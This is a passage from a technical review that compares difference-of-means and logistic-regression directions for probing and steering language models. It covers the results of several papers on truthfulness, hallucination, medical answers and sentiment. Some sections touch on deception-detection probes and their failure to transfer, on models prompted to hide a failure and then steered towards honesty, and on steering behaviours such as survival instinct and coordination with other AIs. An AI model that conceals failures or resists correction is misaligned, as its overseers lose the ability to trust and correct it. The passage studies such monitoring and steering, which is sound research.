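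Mishra and colleagues conclude that the cause probably lies in how the exam's wrong answers were written. Part of the apparent loss between exams may also come from losing answer length as a clue. In their data, the language model that rewrote the texts tended to make correct answers longer, and a classifier that only counted words had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten texts but 0.52 on the original MedMCQA items. When they trained and tested on the original MedQA answers, where length was just as uninformative, the probes averaged 0.653 instead of 0.775. Using the difference of means would not avoid this problem, since δ would include the same clue.

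### Penalty, sample size and pooling

A well-regularised classifier can perform much better than difference of means when the test data resemble the training data and there are thousands of examples. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) tested both methods on distinguishing factual responses from hallucinated ones, which contain false or unsupported content. The tests used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets of ready-made responses. Projection on δ had an average AUROC of 0.834, compared with 0.952 for logistic regression. Logistic regression was better in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 0.09 to 0.16.

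These numbers show that δ is not enough, although the paper's title could suggest that it is. Lee and colleagues support the title with the finding that detection falls to 0.499 once they remove δ from the activations. By the erasure argument, this must happen for any binary concept, at least with enough data. Detection would fall just as far if δ alone were a poor classifier and most of the accuracy came from cancelling noise.

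The treatment of the covariance also made a large difference in their comparison. Logistic regression without a penalty scored 0.928. A linear discriminant with a regularised covariance scored 0.920, which closes 73% of the gap between δ and penalised logistic regression. But when they fully whitened the activations before fitting the penalised classifier, its score fell to 0.790, below that of δ. Full whitening magnifies directions in which the sample happens to vary little, so it amplifies estimation error along with any useful signal.

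Even the "mean shift" of Lee and colleagues is partially corrected, because they rescale every entry of the activation to variance 1 before applying any method. Projecting a rescaled activation on the rescaled δ divides each entry of the original δ by the variance of the matching activation entry, which is nearly the independence rule of Bickel and Levina. The 0.834 is therefore not quite a score for the plain difference of means that Marks and Tegmark used.

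Within a single dataset, the better method depends on the number of examples. With 200 examples or fewer, Lee and colleagues got better results from a method that keeps three dimensions, the first of which is δ, than from logistic regression on the full activation. With 500 or more, logistic regression was ahead. Ng and Jordan described this crossover, but a penalty can change the number of examples at which it occurs. The best penalty for these data was strong, corresponding to a λ of roughly 0.06 to 0.3 in the formula from the first section, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.00125 for the medical probes. Both methods are called L2-regularised logistic regression, but their λ values are not directly comparable because the effect of λ depends on the scale of the activations.

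Grouping methods into families can hide such differences. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) groups mass-mean probing with support vector machines as "geometry-oriented" and logistic regression with neural networks as "statistics-based". Yet on separable data, logistic regression's direction moves from the support vector machine's direction to δ as the penalty grows. The penalty may therefore predict transfer better than the method's family does.

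Pooling, which means averaging activations over the tokens of each response, affects the two estimators differently. If all responses have the same length, δ is the same whether it is computed from pooled activations or from all the tokens. The covariance changes, because pooling removes variation between the tokens of one response, so logistic regression can find a different direction. If the lengths differ, δ changes too, because long responses count for more in an average over tokens than in an average over responses.

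*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) illustrates current practice in detecting deception. It averages activations over all tokens of a response except the last five, standardises them, and uses logistic regression with λ = 1, the best value in a search. Its probes trained on the evaluation datasets themselves had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Scores this high would leave almost no room for one estimator to beat the other on familiar data, so a useful comparison has to use shifted data.

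### Similar directions and successful transfer

The angle between directions fitted on two datasets may not reliably predict transfer. Lee and colleagues report that the δ vectors from their three datasets have an average cosine of about 0.12 in absolute value. Two halves of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, gave δ vectors with a cosine of 0.85, although the halves covered different categories of question.

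They interpret this as evidence that different kinds of hallucination have different directions. But the two halves of TruthfulQA also share formatting and the habits of the people who wrote the answers, which could produce the same pattern. The comparison shows that δ is stable across topics within one dataset, but it doesn't distinguish the effect of hallucination type from the effect of how the dataset was made.

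For the difference of means, the plain cosine does have a direct interpretation. If δ_A and δ_B come from datasets A and B, the gap between the class means of B along a unit vector in the direction of δ_A is

‖δ_B‖ cos(δ_A, δ_B)

A cosine of 0.12 therefore leaves 12% of the gap. If B varied equally in both directions, an AUROC of 0.86 along δ_B would correspond to about 0.55 along δ_A. A negative cosine reverses the order of the two classes' average scores. In a small test with one Qwen model, Lee and colleagues applied the δ from ready-made TruthfulQA responses to responses the model had written itself. The cosine between the old and new δ was −0.095, and the AUROC was 0.477. They did not report the same test for logistic regression, so it is unclear whether its lead on ready-made responses would carry over to the model's own responses.

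The angle is much less informative for classifier directions. In the example from Haufe and colleagues, the readouts h₁ and h₁ + 2h₂ have a cosine of 0.45, yet their AUROCs are 0.98 and 0.9995. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) uses a measure that takes the covariance M of the test data into account:

uᵀMv / (√(uᵀMu) √(vᵀMv))

When M is the total covariance, this is the correlation between the scores that the directions u and v give to the same test examples. For the two readouts it is 0.90.

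In simulations for *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, this similarity explained 96% to nearly 100% of the variation in AUROC on new data, while plain cosine similarity explained 1% to 55%. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* also found a close match between this similarity and AUROC in Llama-3.3-70B, using logistic-regression probes on ten datasets about truthfulness.

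The match occurs because, when v is the linear discriminant of the test data, the similarity equals the correlation of u's scores with the test labels divided by the same correlation for v. It therefore measures how well u classifies the new data relative to the best linear classifier. The similarity explains why some classifiers that look perpendicular transfer well, but it can't predict transfer to a dataset without labels, because computing it requires a probe trained on labelled test data.

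### A wrong direction or a wrong threshold

Low accuracy on a new dataset can have three causes. The direction may be wrong, the threshold may be in the wrong place, or the model may represent the concept less clearly in the new text, in which case no linear probe would do much better. The scores that these studies use differ in which of these causes affect them.

The LessWrong comparison mostly avoids thresholds by checking whether the right answer to a question scores above the wrong ones. This is a lenient test for δ. A feature such as the question's topic has nearly the same value for all the answers, so it cancels when we compare them, even if δ overlaps with it. The linear discriminant removes this kind of interference, but doing so improves its score little on this test. AUROC is stricter because it also compares answers to different questions, and accuracy at a fixed threshold is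 stricter still.

Marks and Tegmark report accuracy, but they centre the activations and fit no bias. If we centre a balanced test set on its own mean, the threshold falls midway between the two classes. The method adapts to a shift in the average activation without new labels, which a deployed probe with a fixed threshold cannot do. If most of the test statements were true, centring would move the threshold towards the true ones and could create errors.

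Mishra and colleagues measured how much the best cutoff on logistic regression's predicted probability changes with writing style. In Llama-3-8B, it was 0.64 for textbook prose, 0.97 for patient language, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for slang. A probe with the textbook cutoff would accept too many answers in patient language and clinical notes, and too few in slang.

Still, the threshold accounts for only a small part of the loss. At a threshold of 0.5, accuracy in Llama-3-8B fell from 74.0% on textbook prose to 59.5% on clinical notes. With the best threshold for each style, it fell from 76.5% to 65.0%, so 11.5 of the 14.5 percentage points of loss remained. Mishra and colleagues chose the best thresholds on the test data, which biases those accuracies upward.

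Only part of the remaining loss is due to the direction. Averaged over the four models, a logistic probe trained on textbook prose had an AUROC of 0.780 on that style and 0.631 on clinical notes. A probe trained on clinical notes reached only 0.684 on them. Training on clinical notes therefore recovers about a third of the drop from 0.780 to 0.631. The other two thirds remain, perhaps because terse notes give the model less information or give the probe less to learn from.

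No comparable measurement of thresholds exists for the difference of means, and nothing in its definition makes its threshold more likely to transfer. If the average activation moves by a vector s between datasets, the scores move by w·s for the classifier and by δ·s for the difference of means. In the earlier example where the test data contained larger cities, the threshold failed for the difference of means and not for the classifier, though the AUROC of the difference of means would not have changed.

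## Interventions that compare the two directions

In the LLaMA-2 models, logistic regression and the difference of means classify Spanish translations as true or false about equally well. Marks and Tegmark also added each direction to the activations while the models labeled such translations true or false. In the 13B model, adding a difference of means fitted on city statements closed 77% of the gap between the model's outputs for false and true translations, while adding the logistic-regression direction closed 13%.

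### Reversing the verdict on a translation

Each prompt began with two labelled examples. The first gave "goat" as the meaning of the Spanish word "fruta" and was labelled FALSE. The second gave "meat" as the meaning of "carne" and was labelled TRUE. The model then had to label a third translation.

Marks and Tegmark edited the activations at the end of the third statement, where their earlier swaps had changed the model's verdict. They added a vector θ if the statement was false and subtracted it if the statement was true. They applied the same θ at each influential layer, and the shifts build up because every layer adds its output to a running total. All the directions came from other datasets, so the experiment also tested transfer.

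Their score is the normalised indirect effect (NIE). Let D be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", averaged over a set of statements. For edits to false statements,

NIE = (D_edited − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

where D_true and D_false come from runs without an edit. If D is 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones, and the edit raises the second number to 0.37, the NIE is 0.77. For edits to true statements, the two classes trade places in the formula. An NIE above 1 means that the edited statements got a more confident verdict than real examples of the other class.

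| Training data | Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | δ | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | δ | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
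| "Larger than" | δ | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | δ | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Probable and improbable text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Probable and improbable text | δ | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13B model, δ had the larger effect in every comparison. On average over the four truth datasets, it closed 65% of the gap for false statements and 80% for true ones, while the logistic regression direction closed 20% and 28%.

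The results for the 70B model give much weaker support. For false statements, the averages were 68% for δ and 58% for logistic regression. For true statements, they were 97% and 99%, so both methods came close to a complete reversal and differed little. With city statements as training data, logistic regression was ahead on true statements, 99% to 89%.

Marks and Tegmark report that δ does better than the logistic regression direction in seven of eight conditions. Their table matches that count if each condition is one truth dataset in one model and the results for the two kinds of edit are averaged. The exception is the 70B model with directions from city statements.

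The two models also differ in where they store the relevant information. In the earlier swaps, the 70B model showed a summary of the statement over its closing punctuation for cities but not for Spanish translations. The smaller gap between the estimators at 70B could therefore be due to where the edit was made as well as to the model's size.

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that needs no labels, looks for a direction along which a statement and its opposite lie far apart. When Marks and Tegmark trained it on statements about cities and their negations, its NIE for false statements in the 13B model was 0.31, compared with 0.33 for logistic regression and 0.85 for δ. All three methods had similar accuracy on the Spanish translations, so accuracy poorly predicted the effect of an edit.

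### A direction for probable text

The last two rows of the table use control directions fitted on probable and improbable text. These directions did worse than chance as truth classifiers on some datasets, but adding the δ from this text to false translations in the 13B model still gave an NIE of 0.70.

This effect is more than twice the best logistic-regression result in the column and almost the same as the 0.71 for the δ from "larger than" statements. A large NIE is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents truth in particular.

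Marks and Tegmark suggest that the control works because the true translations are also the probable ones. Negated translations would separate the effects of truth and probability, which have a correlation of −0.89 in those statements. Adding a truth direction to a false negated statement should push the verdict towards "TRUE", while adding a direction for probable text might do nothing or push it towards "FALSE". The published interventions cover only the affirmative translations.

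The control also changes how the estimators compare. For each estimator, we can measure how much larger the effect is for a direction from city statements than for a direction from probable text. For edits to false statements, this difference is 0.08 for logistic regression and 0.07 for δ in the 13B model. In the 70B model, it is 0.37 for logistic regression and −0.10 for δ, meaning that the δ from cities has a smaller effect than its control. For edits to true statements, the difference is larger for δ in both models. Neither estimator is clearly better on this measure, although δ moves the verdict further in most cases.

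The table has no row for a random vector of the same length as δ. Such a row would show how much of the effect comes from a large disturbance at the end of the statement, regardless of its direction.

### The length of the step

An edit has a direction and a length, and the two estimators did not get the same length. Marks and Tegmark scaled each θ so that adding it to the average false activation would give that activation the same probe score as the average true one. Let w be the probe direction with length one. The shift is then θ = cw, and the rule requires

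w·(μ₋ + cw) = w·μ₊

so that c = w·δ. The step is (w·δ)w, which is the projection of δ on the probe direction. If φ is the angle between w and δ, its length is ‖δ‖ cos φ. For the difference of means, the same rule gives δ itself, at full length. A classifier that turns away from δ therefore gets a shorter push, and the push shrinks further as the angle grows.

For small steps, the effect on the output is the product of the step with a gradient β, as in the section on theoretical arguments. Suppose β, or the part of it that lies in the plane of δ and w, is at an angle ψ from δ on the side towards w. The effect of the logistic-regression step divided by the effect of the δ step is

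cos φ × cos(φ − ψ) / cos ψ

The first factor comes from the shorter length, and the rest comes from the direction. If the lengths were equal, only the part due to direction would remain. The table gives both ratios for directions 60 degrees apart. Values below 1 favour δ.

| Where the model reads the concept | Ratio under the projection rule | Ratio at equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Along δ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
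| Halfway between δ and w | 0.5 | 1 |
| Along w | 1 | 2 |

In the last row, the model reads truth exactly along the probe's weights, which is the best case for steering with w. The two steps still have equal effects under the projection rule, because it sets their lengths so that both change the probe's score by the same amount. The logistic regression step can have the larger effect only if β lies on the far side of w from δ. With steps of equal length, it would have the larger effect whenever β was closer to w than to δ. The design therefore favours the difference of means, at least for steps small enough for the gradient to approximate their effects.

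If the NIE grew in proportion to step length, stretching the logistic-regression step to the length of δ would divide its NIE by cos φ. With a cosine of 0.80, the 13B model's NIE of 0.13 for city statements would rise to 0.16. Reaching 0.77 would require a cosine of 0.17, or an angle of 80 degrees, so length alone could close this gap only if the two directions were nearly perpendicular. Length alone could easily account for the much smaller gap in the 70B model, where a cosine of 0.95 would be enough to raise the NIE from 0.55 to 0.58.

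This calculation may understate the effect of length. As a step gets longer, probabilities often change little at first and then rapidly. If the shorter step stopped just before the rapid change, a modest increase in length could raise the NIE a great deal. A large angle is also possible, because an unpenalised classifier with fewer examples than dimensions can end up far from δ.

Length may also explain a result that Marks and Tegmark found surprising. Adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" training data made the probes more accurate on Spanish translations, but in the 13B model it cut the NIE of δ on false statements from 0.71 to 0.26. In that model, true and false statements separate in roughly opposite directions for the two kinds of comparison. The combined δ is the average of the two separate ones, so they mostly cancel and leave a short vector. That vector may point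 in a better direction for truth even though it shifts the activations less. In the 70B model, where both kinds of comparison separate along a common direction, little should cancel, and the NIE barely changed (0.67 to 0.66).

Rescaling the two directions to equal length, as Sadeghi and Becker do, would remove the advantage that the projection rule gives to δ. Another reasonable standard is to compare the directions when their side effects on the rest of the model's output are equal.

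### Seven behaviours in a chat model

Im and Li compared the estimators on the 7B chat version of Llama 2, using multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours. Each question has one option that shows the behaviour and one that shows its opposite. They steered at layer 13 and used validation questions to choose a multiplier between 0.5 and 3 for each vector. Their main score is the average probability, in per cent, of the answer that shows the behaviour.

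They also measured the change in that probability on questions where the model already favoured the target answer without steering. For free-form answers, GPT-4 scored how well each answer matched the behaviour on a ten-point scale, and the result is the score with the vector added minus the score with it subtracted.

| Behaviour | Multiple choice, δ | Multiple choice, classifier | Already favoured, δ | Already favoured, classifier | Free-form, δ | Free-form, classifier |
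|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 68.9 | 41.7 | −9.1 | +8.8 | 0.22 | −0.10 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 85.7 | 79.5 | −44.4 | +10.7 | 2.28 | 7.58 |
| One-boxing (in Newcomb's problem) | 65.1 | 54.0 | −6.6 | +12.4 | 2.66 | 0.09 |
| Refusal | 87.5 | 79.2 | −33.5 | +2.6 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Self-awareness as an AI | 64.9 | 40.3 | −20.8 | +1.4 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Survival instinct | 61.7 | 43.1 | −53.3 | +7.4 | 0.89 | 1.46 |
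| Wealth seeking | 63.8 | 55.8 | −24.0 | +9.8 | 0.44 | 2.52 |

On multiple-choice questions, δ was ahead for all seven behaviours, by 15 percentage points on average. It also did better on all seven when Im and Li subtracted the vectors to suppress each behaviour.

However, the classifier's vector had a different scale because its length was the standard deviation of the activations along its direction. For balanced classes, the variance along a direction is s² + g²/4, where s is the standard deviation within each class and g is the gap between the class means. If the classes are well separated, s is small compared with g, and the overall standard deviation is only a little more than g/2. The vector for a classifier direction close to δ would then be about half as long as δ. With multipliers up to 3, the largest step would be three times the length of δ for the difference of means and about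 one and a half times for the classifier.

Im and Li report that, for corrigibility, the two methods give similar directions but the classifier's vector has a much smaller scale, and they attribute its weaker result to that scale. By that explanation, at least this comparison reflects length more than direction. If the multiplier chosen for the classifier's vector on the validation questions was often 3, the largest available, a longer vector might have done better.

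The choice of layer may also have favoured δ. They chose layer 13 after comparing layers and locations by the performance of the difference of means. They then used that layer for every method, which keeps the comparison uniform but doesn't test whether the classifier would do better at another layer.

The ranking reverses on questions where the model already favoured the target answer. Adding δ lowered the probability of that answer for all seven behaviours, by as much as 53 points, while adding the classifier's direction raised it for all seven. The better overall score of δ must therefore come from questions the model would otherwise have answered the other way. Im and Li attribute the harm to the vector's purpose, which is to move negative activations to positive ones. An activation that is already positive ends up past the positive mean, where the model may respond unpredictably. A shorter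 vector would overshoot less, so a difference in length could explain this pattern too.

The results for free-form answers are mixed. The difference of means did better on four behaviours, three of them by less than one point, and the classifier did better on three, by larger margins. The classifier's average change was 1.65 points, compared with 1.09 for δ, mostly because of corrigibility. Refusal scores barely varied, averaging between 9.6 and 10 with either vector, whether it was added or subtracted.

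These vectors came from full written answers rather than answer letters, and the multiplier was fixed at 1 or −1. The two formats therefore differ in data, tuning and output, and any of these differences could explain why δ's lead only partly carries over.

Im and Li label the classifier's results "ITI", after the inference-time intervention of Li and colleagues. But Li and colleagues chose the mean shift over the probe's weights, so the low scores in the ITI column are for the option they rejected. Their earlier experiment also favoured δ, as did the LLaMA-2 interventions and the multiple-choice tests.

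### A tuned penalty

These comparisons may have used poor versions of the classifiers. Im and Li, for example, used the plain logistic loss. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of adding a well-chosen penalty. Their method, also called RAPTOR, fits logistic regression with several penalties, keeps the fit with the highest validation accuracy and uses its weights as a steering vector.

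They tested it on six models and six datasets, including statements about cities, film reviews, hate speech and sarcasm. To measure stability, they removed a random 20% of the training examples, refitted the direction, and repeated this 20 times. The table shows the average accuracy at the best layer and, for three of the models, the typical cosine similarity between the refitted directions, averaged over layers.

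| Direction | Accuracy | Similarity between refits |
|---|---|---|
| δ, with the midpoint as threshold | 82.7% | 0.99 |
| Logistic regression, fixed penalty | 83.6% | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression, tuned penalty | 86.6% | 0.90 |

With a fixed penalty, logistic regression was less than one percentage point more accurate than δ at the best layer. Tuning the penalty added another three points and made the direction more stable. A study that compares δ with a single untuned classifier may therefore underestimate the accuracy and stability of logistic regression.

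The difference of means remained the most stable because it averages over all the examples, but stability is weak evidence that a direction is right. A δ that mixes close association with truth will contain the same mixture after each refit. The refits also share most of their data, since two random 80% subsets have about 64% of the full dataset in common, so their directions agree more than directions from independent samples would.

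Scaling the data changes how the penalty affects a steering vector. Gao and colleagues divide each entry of the activation by its standard deviation s_j before fitting, then divide each fitted weight by s_j. This is correct for a classifier because the rescaled weights give the original activations the same scores. With a very strong penalty, the weight on a standardised entry is proportional to δ_j/s_j, so entry j of the final vector is proportional to δ_j/s_j². This is nearly the independence rule, and the resulting vector can point well away from δ.

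Using the standardised weights as a displacement would require multiplying them by s_j instead, and the strong-penalty limit would then be δ. RAPTOR's rule therefore does not reach the plain difference of means, however strong the penalty, unless all the entries have similar variances.

The main steering test in *RAPTOR* cannot show whether the extra accuracy makes the vector better for steering, because success is measured by the probe itself. For each activation, Gao and colleagues choose the steering strength that brings the probe's predicted probability to 0.9999 to add the concept, or to 0.0001 to remove it. The probe's score changes in a known way as the strength increases, so a suitable strength always exists. Almost any direction would therefore give the same 100% success rate in all eight conditions.

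The probe's score can be a poor measure of what the generated text says. In one of their examples, they steered a neutral sentence about social media towards hate speech, and the model wrote "Understanding diverse perspectives fosters a richer and more inclusive society."

In a second test, a language model rated the strength of the target sentiment in the model's responses to neutral prompts about films, on a scale from 1 to 10. On the 160 cases that were valid under every condition, the strength was 1.74 without steering, 2.88 with RAPTOR, and 2.14 with Gaussian Concept Subspace (GCS), which represents a concept by a distribution of directions. This is some evidence that a tuned classifier can steer text, though the effect is small. The test did not include the difference of means, so it does not show which of the two estimators steers better.

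### Where the two directions differ most

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* suggests that the logistic-regression direction might compare most favorably with δ when a concept's classes overlap, as they do for honesty in Qwen, where the two directions had a cosine of 0.80. Its experiments do not test this, because all three of its steering methods use the logistic-regression direction and none uses δ.

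The experiments show that a logistic-regression direction can have a strong effect. The researchers gave each model a system prompt that told it to hide a failure, and a language model rated the honesty of its answers from 0 to 100. The simplest method adds a multiple of the same projected step that Marks and Tegmark used. It raised honesty from 31 to 80 in Qwen and from 24 to 75 in Llama, compared with 94 and 93 under an honest system prompt. Steering thus recovered 78% of the lost honesty in Qwen and 74% in Llama. The share was no smaller in Qwen, where w and δ differ more.

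These results needed long steps. Of the five multipliers tested, from 1 to 5, the best for honesty was 5 in Qwen and 4 in Llama. Marks and Tegmark used a multiplier of 1, though at several layers. A weak effect at one step length is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a direction. But long steps can harm a model's other abilities, and in Llama this method lowered accuracy on the general knowledge test MMLU by about 13 percentage points.

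It also mattered which tokens were steered. When the researchers steered only the response tokens, not the prompt, honesty in Llama reached 38 instead of 75, with the same direction, layer and multiplier. Different papers' comparisons of the two estimators are hard to combine when such choices vary.

For compassion, a comparison with δ would have shown almost nothing, because the two directions have a cosine of 0.98 and their effects could differ very little. Even the honesty directions in Qwen might steer similarly. If w and δ have a cosine of 0.80 and β lies between them, equal small steps along each have effects in a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25. Changing the multiplier from 4 to 5 makes as much difference as the extremes of that range. A larger difference would require that β not lie between w and δ, or that the two directions be much further apart.

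The classifier's one practical advantage in this work is its threshold, which two of the three methods use to steer a token only if its score falls on the dishonest or dismissive side. This could avoid some of the harm that Im and Li found on questions where the model already favoured the target answer. The method that reflects activations across the boundary kept MMLU accuracy within about three points of the unsteered model.

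The threshold can fail on unfamiliar text, as thresholds did for the medical probes. In Llama, many tokens in ordinary benchmark questions scored below the honesty boundary, although they had nothing to do with honesty. The method that moves every token below the boundary to a fixed target score changed these tokens too, and MMLU accuracy fell from 82.2% to 65.8%.

Using the classifier's threshold does not require pushing along its weights. With w of length one, the edit

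h → h + [(s − w·h) / (w·δ)] δ

brings the probe's score to a target s but moves the activation along δ. LEACE divides the work between two vectors in a similar way. Comparing this edit with an edit along w, on the same tokens and with the same target score, would test the direction of the push separately from the decision to intervene. It would still give δ the longer step, by a factor of 1/cos φ, or 1.25 for honesty in Qwen.

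## Steering strength along the path between the two directions

In the earlier interventions, steering with a classifier's weights often changed the model's output less than steering with δ, but the classifier's vector was usually shorter. Sadeghi and Becker designed an experiment to separate the effect of direction from that of length. They steered with directions along the path w_λ, which runs from the covariance-corrected end to the difference of means, and scaled each step so that every direction disturbed unrelated text by the same amount. The study is a recent preprint, and no other group seems to have published a replication or critique.

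### What they measured

Sadeghi and Becker studied truthfulness and sentiment in instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truthfulness, they computed δ and Σ from 2,944 true and false answers to 408 TruthfulQA questions and kept the other 409 questions for testing. For sentiment, they estimated δ and Σ from 1,000 Yelp reviews and tested on another 1,000. They took activations from one layer slightly before the middle of each model.

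The 14 directions were the difference of means and w_λ for 13 values of λ, from τ/1,000 to 1,000τ, where τ is the average within-class variance per dimension. All of them come from a formula, so the results apply to trained logistic-regression probes only by analogy.

To test reading, they calculated the AUROC of each direction on the held-out texts. To test steering, they added a‖h‖w to the activation h, so a = 0.1 means a step one tenth as long as the activation. On TruthfulQA, the steering effect is the change in the answer margin, which is the log-likelihood of the true answer minus that of the most likely false one. For sentiment, they gave the model the first 24 words of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was". The steering effect here is the change in the log odds of eight positive next words, such as "great", against eight negative ones, such as "terrible".

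In LLaMA, δ raised the average answer margin by 0.33, which makes the true answer about 1.4 times as likely relative to the best false one. A shift of that size changes which answer is more likely only on questions where the two were already close, so a higher average margin does not necessarily mean higher accuracy.

### Equal disturbance of neutral text

Sadeghi and Becker measured the side effect of a step with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. K is the average divergence between the model's next-word probabilities with and without steering, measured after each of 200 Wikipedia sentences. The budget was the K that δ produced at a = 0.1, or at a = 0.01 in Gemma, whose activation vectors are far longer. This was between 0.001 and 0.003 nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.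 They steered with every direction at six strengths and interpolated to find each one's effect at this budget.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, give the reason for matching KL instead of length. For a small step of length c along a unit vector v,

K ≈ ½c² vᵀFv

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to a step in each direction. If β is the gradient of the behaviour we want to change, the step changes that behaviour by about c(v·β). At a fixed K, the change is therefore

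√(2K) × (v·β) / √(vᵀFv)

With equal lengths, a direction can win simply because the model's output is sensitive to it in general. Dividing by √(vᵀFv) removes that advantage.

The choice of scale can reverse a comparison. Suppose a step of length one changes the behaviour by 1 along δ and by 0.6 along w, but produces four times as much KL divergence along δ as along w. The effect along δ is larger at equal length, but at equal KL divergence the step along w can be twice as long, which raises its effect to 1.2. The rule that Marks and Tegmark used, which scales each step by the probe's own score, would instead shorten the step along w. If the cosine between the directions is 0.3, that step would have length 0.3 and an effect of only 0.18.

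We can also compare directions by fixing the effect on the target and measuring the disturbance. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) does this in Gemma-3-4B, using a linear probe for third-person verb forms. Adding the probe direction reached the target probability but also changed probabilities that should have stayed the same, such as the combined probability of "maintain" and "maintains". For small steps, fixing the effect ranks directions the same way as fixing the disturbance, because the effect and √K both grow in proportion to the step's length.

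When the budget is set on neutral text, a step that barely changes the continuation of a Wikipedia sentence may still disrupt the answer to a question. Luo and colleagues note that the match holds only for the chosen neutral text, number of tokens and model.

### Where reading and steering peak

The table gives the range of λ over which each measure is within one standard error of its best value.

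| Concept | Model | Best AUROC | Best λ for reading | Best λ for steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.960 | τ to 3τ | 316τ |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.961 | τ | 100τ to 316τ |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.968 | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.981 | 3τ | 32τ |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.966 | 3τ | 32τ |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.978 | τ | 10τ to 32τ |

In all six cases, the best steering direction is closer to δ than the best reading direction is. The AUROC falls from 0.96–0.98 near τ to 0.60–0.89 at δ.

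Even at λ = 100τ, the factor λ/(e + λ) shrinks δ along the axes with the largest variance e. δ loses about 1% of its component along an axis of average variance, but half along an axis with variance 100τ. In 4,000 dimensions the variances add up to 4,000τ, so no more than 40 axes can have a variance that large. The best steering directions are thus close to δ, with the components along a few very noisy axes reduced. At λ = τ, δ loses half its component even along an axis of average variance.

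How much steering strength differs between the two directions depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had 21% of the effect of δ in LLaMA, 25% in Qwen and 64% in Gemma. Shorter steps cannot explain the weaker effect, because the budget allowed steps at the probe end to be 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as the step along δ. The probe-based scale would have made them less than half as long as the step along δ, since the cosine between the two directions was 0.25 to 0.46.

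For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as δ, with 99% to 111% of its effect. Intermediate directions did better than either. Sadeghi and Becker chose the best λ on half of the test reviews and measured its effect on the other half, where it exceeded δ's effect by 27% to 56%. The same procedure gave no clear gain for truthfulness. The largest gain was 9.6%, in Qwen, just below the 10% they had required in advance.

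Gemma's δ steered both truthfulness and sentiment, although its AUROC was only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that models are easier to steer on datasets whose classes separate well along δ, but it compares datasets, using the same kind of vector for each, while Sadeghi and Becker compare directions on one dataset. Both results could hold because separation along δ may indicate how consistently a dataset expresses a concept without indicating which direction will steer best. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* also finds no significant correlation between how well datasets separate along δ and along the linear discriminant. Gemma is an extreme case, with excellent separation near one end of the path and hardly any at the other.

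### Other layers and other budgets

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, with six directions instead of 14. The steering optimum was closer to δ than the reading optimum in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where steering with δ had no effect. In four of the 59, the two ranges overlapped, but the steering range extended further towards δ. The combinations share three models and two sets of texts, so they amount to far fewer than 60 independent tests.

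The finding that δ is nearly optimal for truthfulness is less general. It holds around the middle layers, where δ steers most strongly, but at several other layers an intermediate direction was clearly better. At layer 20 of Qwen, the direction at λ = 10τ raised the answer margin by 0.30, compared with 0.13 for δ. Both gains were smaller than the 0.59 from δ at layer 14, although the two layers had different budgets.

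The size of the budget mattered little. For budgets between a quarter of the original K and four times K, the best steering direction was always at 3τ or beyond. It was δ itself only for truthfulness in Qwen at the largest budget.

### How much the component along δ explains

Suppose a step affects the behaviour only through its component along δ. This is the simplest version of the pattern argument, and it amounts to assuming that β is parallel to δ. The effect of w_λ relative to δ should then be

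(a_λ / a_δ) × cos(w_λ, δ)

where a_λ and a_δ are the strengths at which the two directions use up the budget. Sadeghi and Becker took the strengths and cosines from their data and compared this prediction with the measured effects. Each cell gives the predicted ratio followed by the measured one.

| Concept | Model | λ = τ | λ = 10τ | λ = 100τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.38 / 0.21 | 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.96 / 1.00 |
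| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.33 / 0.25 | 0.79 / 0.80 | 1.11 / 1.12 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.33 / 0.64 | 0.53 / 1.07 | 0.58 / 1.03 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.59 / 0.76 | 0.93 / 1.21 | 1.12 / 1.29 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.63 / 0.79 | 1.03 / 1.42 | 1.19 / 1.51 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.57 / 1.00 | 0.83 / 1.27 | 0.86 / 1.16 |

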